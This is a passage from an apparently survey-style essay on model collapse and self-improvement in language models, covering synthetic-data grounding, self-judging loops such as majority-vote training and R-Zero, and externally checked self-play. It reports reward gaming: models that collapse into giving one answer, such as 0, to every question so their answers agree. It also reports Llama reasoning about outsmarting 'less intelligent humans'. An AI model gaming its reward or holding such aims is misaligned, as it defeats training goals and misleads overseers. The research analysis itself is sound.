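In an accumulating chain, the original data make up half the training set in the second generation, a third in the next, and eventually almost none of it. This conflicts with the first version of Zenil's paper, which held that collapse becomes inevitable once the share of outside data tends to zero. A later version, Zenil (2026), in *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving*, withdraws that claim. It uses a simple model of grounding, which means any corrective influence on a loop that does not come from the model's own current output:

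$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

Here P is the distribution of the outside data, $Q_t$ is the model after t generations, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of outside data in the next training set. Subtracting P from both sides gives

$$Q_{t+1} - P = (1-\alpha_t)(Q_t - P)$$

so each generation multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha_t$.

Suppose the share is $1/(t+2)$, which gives one half, one third, one quarter and so on. The error shrinks by factors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and most of the terms in their product cancel, leaving $1/(t+1)$. After 99 generations, 1% of the initial error remains, and it goes on falling towards zero. With a share of $1/(t+2)^2$, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is

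$$\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

This tends to one half, so half of the initial error never goes away. The share of outside data tends to zero in both cases, but the error disappears only if the shares add up to infinity. They do in the first case, but in the second their total is finite.

The correction is sound, but it assumes that every model matches its training mixture perfectly. If each generation also adds a random error of constant size, a share of $1/(t+2)$ is not enough, because the pull towards the outside data weakens while new errors are still being added, and the model's average wanders without limit. The first version's conclusion is therefore right for samples of fixed size. If the samples grow in proportion to the square of the generation number, the random error also dies out, and the amount of outside data rises in every generation even though its share falls.

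The same equation helps explain why a small constant share of outside data may not help much. With 10% outside data, the variance of the accumulated error levels off at about five times what a single generation adds, while with 1% it reaches about fifty times. This is consistent with the minor damage that Shumailov and colleagues saw when they kept 10% of the original data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) similarly reports that small fixed proportions of human text do not stop collapse but sufficient amounts do.

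Some kinds of grounding can't be measured as a share of the training text. Zenil points out that a proof checker can constrain what a model learns even when nearly all of that text is synthetic.

### Recursive training on a capable model

The early language experiments used weak models, so their results might not apply to better ones. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose training text is public. In each round a model wrote one billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pretraining on that text. They ran three rounds, prompting the model with 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original training text.

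After three rounds, every version's average score on six benchmarks had fallen by 0.9 to 2.2 points, from starting values of 59.9 for the smaller model and 65.3 for the larger one. Perplexity on the original training text rose by 5% to 9%. The only exception was a temporary fall in the larger model's perplexity after an unprompted first round, but its benchmark scores dropped at the same time.

The researchers also had the smaller model write three times as much text and kept a third of it, selected by how predictable it was to the model. Keeping the middle third brought the average score back to 59.9, so this crude filter prevented the loss but produced no gain. As a control, they trained the models on a billion tokens of real text. The smaller model's score rose to 60.6 or 66.3, depending on the source. The larger model's score hardly changed, whereas training on model-written text had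 lowered it.

It is less clear that lost diversity caused the decline. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between benchmark scores and how similar the generated texts were to each other on average, though average similarity is a poor test of whether rare cases are missing. GPT-4o judged the original text better than the synthetic text in at least 77% of comparisons, which suggests that the models were mainly learning from worse writing.

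Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported successes probably come from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence into the loop". The first claim is well supported for models of this size, but the second goes beyond the experiment, which didn't test any of the successful pipelines with the human contribution removed. A person who writes a filtering rule once has contributed something, but the rule may then work entirely through the model's own judgements. Whether that counts as external intelligence depends partly on how the term is defined.

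### Synthetic text in current training

Developers still train models on synthetic text despite the risk of collapse. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues call it a standard component of training. Nvidia used language models to rephrase about two trillion tokens of web text for its Nemotron-CC dataset. Several recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 models. After pretraining its own SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained it almost entirely on text from two other companies' models.

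Much of the model-written text used for training is rewritten from existing documents. Niklaus and colleagues had a model turn web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical word problems with solutions. By default they used pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, and mixed the results half and half with original web text. Small models trained on the word-problem mixture averaged 15.3 on a set of 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for those trained on the best collection of ordinary web text and 11.8 for those trained on the collection that had supplied the pages. A generator with one billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion, which suggests that most of the value came from the original pages and the new format rather than from the generator's own knowledge.

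Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rephrased web pages with textbooks that a model wrote from outlines. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such speed-up. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, and a mixture containing two thirds textbooks also fell short. The theory of grounding would predict this, because a rephrased page keeps what its human author knew, including rare facts, while a generated textbook contains mostly what the generator finds likely. These experiments covered only one generation, so they don't show how errors build up over many generations.

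These results count against a very pessimistic reading of the theory. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes strong model collapse, in which a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even if as little as 0.1% of the data is synthetic. Kang and colleagues saw no such effect when the share of rephrased text was hundreds of times larger, although collapse may still occur with other kinds of text or far larger datasets.

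Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment had counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required the error to keep growing, took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

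Catastrophic collapse does not seem to have happened in practice, and Schaeffer and colleagues think it unlikely as long as developers keep their real data and improve their filters. They do expect models to lose some rare material, but they can't say how much. Such losses would be easy to miss, since a model could improve on every popular benchmark while getting worse at a minor dialect. They are also hard to trace to synthetic text because, as *SynthSentry* (2026) notes, earlier research on collapse offers no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text contains any.

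Some training on synthetic text involves no feedback loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other, and finds that a model can train on only synthetic text without collapsing if its sources are stable. SmolLM3's sources seem stable in this sense, as long as the models that taught it do not learn from it in turn.

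### Collapse as an argument against self-improvement

Model collapse experiments show that training fails when the data is repeatedly replaced with unfiltered text from the latest model. The results with OLMo-2 make it hard to blame this on weak models. Sceptics sometimes cite model collapse as experimental proof that a model cannot improve by training on its own writing, but the failure depends on the procedure. Keeping the original data was enough to stop the damage in the children's-story experiment, and if wrong answers are discarded before each round of training, the best possible successor is no longer a copy of the current model.

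*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that selecting among a model's outputs adds information. A random passage from an old model may be useless to a new one, but choosing it as the best of 1,024 can add up to 10 bits. The essay also argues that collapse results do not apply to any actual training, because developers never throw away all their real data. That is a fair description of pretraining today, but it does not show that models can improve without limit on their own, since keeping the old data only prevents decline. To improve, a model trained on its own outputs also needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad.

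## How far can a model improve when it is its own judge?

A model may be able to recognise good answers that it seldom produces. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour, and many problems in mathematics and programming are also easier to check than to solve. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this a computational gap. They also describe a factual gap, as when someone recognises a name they could not recall, and an aesthetic gap, as when a reader can tell that a poem is good without being able to write one.

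A model that judges answers better than it writes them can write many answers, judge them, and train on the ones that pass. How far it can improve this way depends on which mistakes it misses when judging.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a definition that later research has built on. Let J(f) be the average true score of model f's answers on a task. A judge g rates the answers, and a filter keeps or favours those with high ratings. If $f_g$ is the distribution of answers after filtering, the generation-verification gap is

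$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

When f and g are the same model, the gap is how much the model can gain by judging itself. The gap differs from the judge's accuracy, because even an excellent judge adds nothing if all the answers are equally good. Measuring the gap requires the correct answers, though the loop runs without them.

A model can improve by judging its own answers only if those answers vary in quality, its ratings favour the better ones, and its successor learns to reproduce the filtered answers. If the successor scores within ε of the filtered answers, it improves on the original model by at least the difference between the filtered and original scores, minus ε.

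Song and colleagues had base models write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics questions and rate every answer. They then measured the gap in accuracy between the answers favored by the model's own ratings and its answers overall. The smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every method of judging, even though some of their answers were right. In larger models, with suitable judging methods, the gap grew with pretraining compute when measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement. The gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger generator. When the researchers repeated the self-improvement loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds for models of every size, and the answers became less diverse.

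### Errors the judge cannot see

Arithmetic shows why a loop like this can stall. Suppose that of 100 answers, 40 are right, 10 have hidden errors that the judge cannot detect, and 50 have visible errors. The judge passes 90% of the right answers, 90% of those with hidden errors and 10% of those with visible errors. That leaves 36 right answers, 9 with hidden errors and 5 with visible errors, so accuracy rises from 40% to 72%.

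If the successor reproduces this mixture and the same judge filters its answers, accuracy reaches 79.0% in the second round and 79.9% in the third. After t rounds it is

$$\frac{0.8}{1+9^{-t}}$$

which approaches 80% and never passes it. The judge removes visible errors very efficiently, but it treats right answers and hidden errors alike, so they stay at four to one. The gap is 32 points at first, then 7, then 0.9.

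Small changes in how the judge treats the hidden errors make a large difference in the long run:

| Hidden errors the judge passes | Accuracy after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 82% | 93% | 100% |
| 90% | 72% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 71% | 77% | 70% | 0% |

A judge with even a slight ability to detect the hidden errors eventually removes them. A judge that slightly prefers them, perhaps because they sound more confident, produces a few rounds of improvement followed by a long decline. These cases look almost the same after one round, so a successful first round is weak evidence of where a loop will end up.

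The example assumes that the judge never changes and that the successor learns nothing beyond the mixture of answers. In real training, all the answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one question can also correct the answer to another or make it wrong.

### What sharpening brings out

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked how a model can improve by judging its own answers, given that the data-processing inequality rules out new information. They suggest that a model has "hidden knowledge" that it can use to judge an answer but has trouble using to write one.

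Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it chooses equally among ten endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it chooses one ending 90% of the time, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and so misses the model's most likely answer. Finding the most likely complete answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is quick.

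Sharpening moves a model's probability towards answers it already rates highly, without adding outside information. The rating, or self-reward, can be any score that comes from the model alone. Huang, Block and colleagues mainly study the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the base model gives to answer y when asked question x. One way to sharpen the model is to sample many answers to each question and fine-tune it on the likeliest. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

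$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

The method raises each probability to a power that depends on β, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and two wrong answers have 30% each, β = 1 raises the right answer to 47% and β = 1/4 raises it to 68%. If one of the 30% answers is right instead, β = 1/4 cuts it to 16%.

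The theory also depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to high-quality answers, because filtering cannot select an answer that the model almost never produces. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method limited to ordinary samples from the base model does substantially better than filtering. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can, in theory, succeed with less coverage.

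These theorems are about reaching answers with high self-reward, but only experiments can show whether those answers are correct. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most likely token at each step. For one small model, correct answers to competition problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved the models tested, so they kept some of the benefit of the search in their parameters.

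### Training on majority votes

Agreement is a simple form of self-reward. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes an early version in which a model reasons its way to several answers for each question and then trains on the reasoning behind the most consistent one. The usual justification is a formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for N answers, each independently right with probability p:

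$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

With p above one half, this tends to 1 as N grows. In practice, p can be lower, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. A right answer with a probability of 30% wins easily if the other 70% is spread over dozens of wrong answers. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 35%, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for training: rewarding the most likely answer to a question drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is right.

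In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied majority voting to reinforcement learning. They gave a model the questions from a test without the answers. The model answered each question 64 times, the most common answer became the label, and the training algorithm rewarded responses that matched it. The labels changed as the model changed. Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. The average for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 26.8% to 35.0%.

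After training, the Qwen model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This would be hard to explain if the model had only learned to copy the original votes. On one test, it also did nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers to the same questions.

Zuo and colleagues explain the success partly by how rewards work. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong label, and correctly got no reward. This explanation seems weaker than it looks. If a model solves 12.9% of the problems, a judge that rejected every answer would be right about 87% of the time but would teach the model nothing. Also, when a label is wrong, every response that gets a reward is wrong too.

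Some of the improvement may also have had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest problems in one test and 22% of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty limited its score. Training on the easiest problems raised its score on them to 71% and cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned to finish its answers within that limit. On the hardest problems, its score rose only to 39%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this kind of training improved performance on some competition problems and worsened it on others, and attributes the declines to repeatedly rewarding wrong majority answers.

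### Models that write their own questions

A model that trains on test questions still depends on people to write them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, removed the need for human-written questions with a method called Crescent. A short prompt gets the model to write mathematics questions, a filter removes near-duplicates, and a majority vote selects the answers. Fine-tuning on these questions and answers improved the model's mathematical reasoning and preserved its general abilities. The data also worked well for training weaker models.

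Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made the questions adapt to the model. They trained two copies of a base model: a Challenger, which writes questions, and a Solver, which answers each one ten times. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

$$1 - 2\,\lvert \hat p - \tfrac12\rvert$$

This is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed, with the most common answer as the label. The researchers also tried one model in both roles.

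With a four-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics tests started at 42.6%. It then changed as follows, with Google's Gemini as the reference for whether labels were right:

| Round | Test accuracy, two models | Labels right, two models | Test accuracy, one model | Labels right, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
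| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. In a separate check of the first three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The two references are imperfect and give different percentages, but both show a steep fall. Accuracy fell partly because the Challenger's questions became harder.

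Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. The four-billion-parameter model was still improving when about half its labels were wrong, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in the first round, when 29% of its labels were wrong, and then declined. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a loss of diversity or a growing bias also contributed. They think the single-model version did worse because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

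### How agreement goes wrong

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran majority-vote training for longer, using three collections of mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and other problems to test it. In every case the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers, and at its peak it was roughly twice as accurate as the base model. On the hardest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The same thing happened on an easier collection after more than two passes through the data.

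The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned the maximum reward because a majority-vote reward measures only whether a model's answers to a question agree with each other, and they agree perfectly if the model gives the same answer regardless of the question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model trained on science questions. When asked how much sugar a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. Every other attempt also ended in 0, so the answers earned full reward for agreeing. The model still knew how to solve these problems, but training had taught it not to use that knowledge in its final answers.

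Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or prevent the collapse. One was to decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on a set of problems with known answers, equal to 1% of the training collection. This works well but brings in outside information. Training on the easiest third of the problems also helped, and the model could identify these without outside help by how strongly its answers agreed. Taking all the labels from the original model helped too, because it stopped them from drifting during training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority votes fell sharply in three other Qwen models, but stayed stable with a method that also used rephrased versions of the questions. Rephrasing may expose tricks that a model has learned for one particular wording.

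### When is agreement evidence?

Sceptics object that a model's agreement with itself is not evidence that it is right. If a model has a mistaken belief, asking it the same question 64 times doesn't provide an independent check on that belief. Others reply that many of a model's errors are independent of each other, so they cancel out across repeated answers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows that labeling errors can cancel across questions even when they do not cancel within any single question. In reinforcement learning, each question in a batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the training algorithm adds these pushes together. In the models measured, a question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push in the same direction.

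Suppose someone reverses each correct reward, 1 or 0, with probability ε. A reward r becomes, on average,

$$(1-\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$$

The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same question, so the constant term ε cancels. With 20% of rewards reversed at random, the expected update is 60% as large but points in the same direction.

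More generally, let a fraction ε of B questions have wrong labels, and suppose that the errors and the correct pushes are equally large. Let $\rho_e$ measure how closely the errors on different questions align, and $\rho_g$ how closely the correct pushes do. Then the size of the misdirected part of the update, R, relative to the correct update is given by

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

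When 30% of the labels are wrong, $\rho_g$ = 0.02 and the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.08 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors align with $\rho_e$ = 0.04, R is 0.45 for the smaller batch and still 0.43 for the larger one, because no amount of extra data removes a shared error.

Wilson and colleagues compared rewards by the cosine between each one's expected update and the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the reward pushes the model away from it. Majority voting had a cosine of 0.997 on one small Qwen model and was within the margin of error of 1 on all five models tested. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the estimated cosine was 1.01, also within error of 1. When they instead reversed 20% by a rule, withholding rewards from the longest right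 answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. At 31%, the rule-based errors made the cosine negative.

The same research includes evidence that a model can correct its own majority answers. The base model got 66 of 134 hard problems held out from training wrong by majority vote. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it got 13 of those 66 right, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

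Training on true answers still improved the model more than majority-vote training did. On 500 competition problems, single-answer accuracy rose by 26 points with true answers and 24 with majority votes, but the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose by about 10 points with true answers and fewer than 3 with majority votes. Majority-vote training mostly made the model better at giving, in a single answer, what it would already have reached by voting, as the sharpening account predicts. These training runs were short and used one Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

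Sceptics are right that repeated samples on a single question can reveal only which answer the model favours. Majority voting can still help the model improve across a varied batch of questions if its mistakes have little in common. It fails for errors that recur from question to question, such as widespread misconceptions or a preference for long or confident answers. Training can also turn independent errors into shared ones. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake on nearly every question, and that mistake wins the majority vote each time. This probably explains why majority voting can match true answers at first and fail hundreds of steps later, although nobody has yet traced how errors align over the full course of a collapse.

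### Facts the judge remembers wrongly

A model that judges its own answers cannot detect errors caused by outdated facts, but it could in principle use its ability to recognise correct answers to restore facts it can no longer recall. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce the answers much more than their ability to recognise them.

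The researchers then rewrote the training sentences with a new answer. The models began giving the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they could accept both the new and the old one. A filter based on that judgement would pass an outdated answer as readily as a current one, as in the 80% example.

The same researchers tested leading models from OpenAI and Google on past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For well-documented recent events, the models could produce and recognise the right answer. For obscure or older events, they could often recognise the answer but not produce it, or could do neither. Reasoning for longer lets a model check a calculation by redoing it, but may not help much with facts like these, because the model cannot derive a past lottery result from anything else it knows.

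### Knowing when to stop

The 15-round loop that Wang and colleagues studied was R-Zero. If $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round t, and the small model they fitted to each round matches it perfectly, their measure of new material equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how far the text has moved, and the rest measures the change in its unpredictability. A value of zero can therefore mean that the text has stopped changing, or that it is still changing but becoming more predictable at the same rate. Either would be a reason to stop a loop that has no other source of information.

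In the R-Zero run, the measure reached zero before accuracy peaked, while four more familiar signals, including text diversity and the randomness of the model's choices, fluctuated without giving a clear warning. Wang and colleagues propose stopping when the measure stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row, a rule that doesn't require knowing the true answers. They report the same pattern in five other methods.

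Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed such loops in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and concluded that most level off quickly, mainly because the model's feedback to itself is unreliable. They treat model collapse as a separate obstacle that even a model with perfect knowledge of itself would face. How soon a loop levels off varies. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a loop for models that handle images as well as text. Its accuracy was still rising in the fifth and last round, but five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would have continued.

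Sun et al. (2026) estimate the limit of a self-improvement loop by fitting a mathematical model to its training results (*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*). They also find that when only a little outside data is available, adding it early or late makes little difference to the language model's final performance.

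## What changes when something outside the model checks the answers?

An external check is a test of correctness whose result the model does not decide, such as a proof checker, a program run, a game's rules or an experiment. In the earlier example, a model gives 40 right answers in 100, and its own judge does not detect 10 of the 60 wrong ones. If the model relies on that judge, its accuracy levels off at 80%. A sound external check rejects all 60 wrong answers, so a successor trained on the rest learns only from right answers.

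### Self-play in board games

Game-playing programs learned this way before language models did. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using a separate network for each game that started with random parameters.

Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result. Before moving, the program explores many continuations, mostly along moves the network rates highly, and records how often it tried each one. These frequencies, π, are usually a better guide than p, because they reflect what happens several moves later. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

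$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

The first term ties training to the rules of the game. If the network wrongly predicts that a sacrifice wins, it will lose games by playing it, and training will lower that prediction. The second term resembles sharpening, since it trains the network to choose immediately the moves it could already find by searching.

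AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) generating games. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it had discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own.

Self-play doesn't have the same effect without an outside check like the rules of chess. In Chen and colleagues' method, SPIN, a language model trains against its own previous version. The model provably converges to the distribution of its training examples, so it stops improving once it matches them. They also report that when language models hold long conversations with themselves, the conversations drift towards the same few states whatever the topic.

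### Independence from people and isolation from the world

Zenil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In a closed distributional loop, a model generates examples and its successor learns to match them. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may generate almost everything, but a rule, checker or measurement determines what counts as success. AlphaZero works like this, as does AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by running and scoring them. In a mechanism-seeking loop, the system builds an explicit explanation, such as an equation or causal model, derives a prediction that was not in its data, and tests it.

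Zenil and colleagues argue that a system with an external check can still be improving itself. They reply to the objection that the check, not the system, supplies the direction by saying that this confuses independence from people with isolation from the world. A system that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its proofs to a checker may need no human help, yet the results can show at any time that it is wrong. A large collection of human text may correct few of a model's errors if it repeats what the model already knows.

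The objection is correct that AlphaZero did not choose its goal or discover the rules. But recursive self-improvement only requires that the improved system be better at making the next improvement, and AlphaZero met that condition within each game. We also usually say that scientists learn for themselves, even though experiments can prove them wrong. Sceptics can still fairly say that a closed loop lacks this source of correction. But needing outside checks does little to slow a loop when the checks run on a computer, because the loop does not have to wait for people.

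### What a sealed system needs

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) considers a system that receives nothing from outside once it has started. An agent learns inside it, while an outside observer judges whether the agent is improving but can't send that judgement into the system. Such a system can contain a proof checker, so it isn't necessarily a closed loop. Schaul calls recursive self-improvement through language in a sealed system "Socratic learning", after Socrates, who sought knowledge by questioning people rather than collecting observations.

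Schaul argues that an agent in a sealed system can master any capability under these conditions:

- **Feedback:** it is informative enough to learn from and aligned with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience is broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent has enough capacity and computing power.

More hardware can solve the problem of scale, but not the other two problems. The observer's judgement can't enter the system, so the designers must build in a substitute that stays accurate as the agent changes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's behaviour in response to feedback but doesn't fix errors in the feedback itself. The usual substitutes all have drawbacks. Next-token prediction is grounded in real text but only loosely related to what users want. Human preferences reflect what users want but come from outside the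 system. A network trained to predict those preferences can run inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

Coverage is hard because the agent generates its own experience and can drift into a narrow part of it.

Schaul proposes having the agent play many language games. A language game is a set of rules for an interaction in text and a program that scores each player. Debates and negotiations can take this form. A reliable score is much easier to define for one narrow game than for everything an agent might say, and a large variety of games would provide coverage. A "meta-critic" would choose which games to play, based partly on what the agent had learned from them. Eventually the agent could write new games itself.

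This makes the feedback problem easier but doesn't remove it, because someone or something must still decide which games are worth playing. Schaul concedes that an agent that both writes and selects its games has no well-defined score for how well it does this. The position paper includes no experiments.

Schaul's worked example is an imagined agent that does mathematics. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in one collection, and can add lemmas (intermediate results) to a second collection for later use. A program called Lean checks every step of every proof. As the lemmas accumulate, the agent eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2024. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, so the example shows little about subjects that have no equivalent of Lean.

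### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own programming exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks answers by running programs. One language model both proposes exercises and solves them. To propose an exercise, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

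As solver, the model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a short description and several inputs with their outputs. In the last case, the system tests the program on examples the model hasn't seen, so storing the visible answers doesn't help.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid exercise is

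$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer gets a reward of 0.9 for an exercise that the solver gets right once in ten attempts, and no reward for one that the solver never gets right. This pushes the proposer towards exercises that are hard but solvable. R-Zero could not directly reward its Challenger for such exercises because it measured only how often answers agreed, and answers can also disagree when a question makes no sense.

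The models trained only on these programming exercises, but their average scores rose on mathematics tests as well:

| Starting model | Code, before | Code, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
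| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The seven-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, while the best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. That lead depended on the starting model, since the same method took the general-purpose version of Qwen only to 46.8. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7. Self-play without human exercises therefore matched ordinary fine-tuning for the general-purpose model, which is impressive, but it didn't exceed what developers could already achieve.

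"Zero data" also refers only to this stage of training. The base models had already read a vast amount of human code and mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues report some disturbing reasoning from the Llama model, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They give few examples, and the cause is unclear. But running a program checks only the answer, so it would not penalise such reasoning.

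### Checking the questions as well as the answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which checks a loop of this kind needed. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the outputs of programs it had written. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Separately, they rewarded the model either for correct predictions or for agreement among its own 16 predictions. They repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language whose programs always have one definite output.

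| Filter on programs | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correctness | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, the Python training set filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals. The solver learned nothing useful from having its answers checked against such outputs. With the filter on, even the agreement reward worked, presumably because most questions had definite answers that correct attempts could agree on. The gains in the simple language could partly be chance, because that test had only 150 questions, but the collapse under the agreement reward was much larger than those gains.

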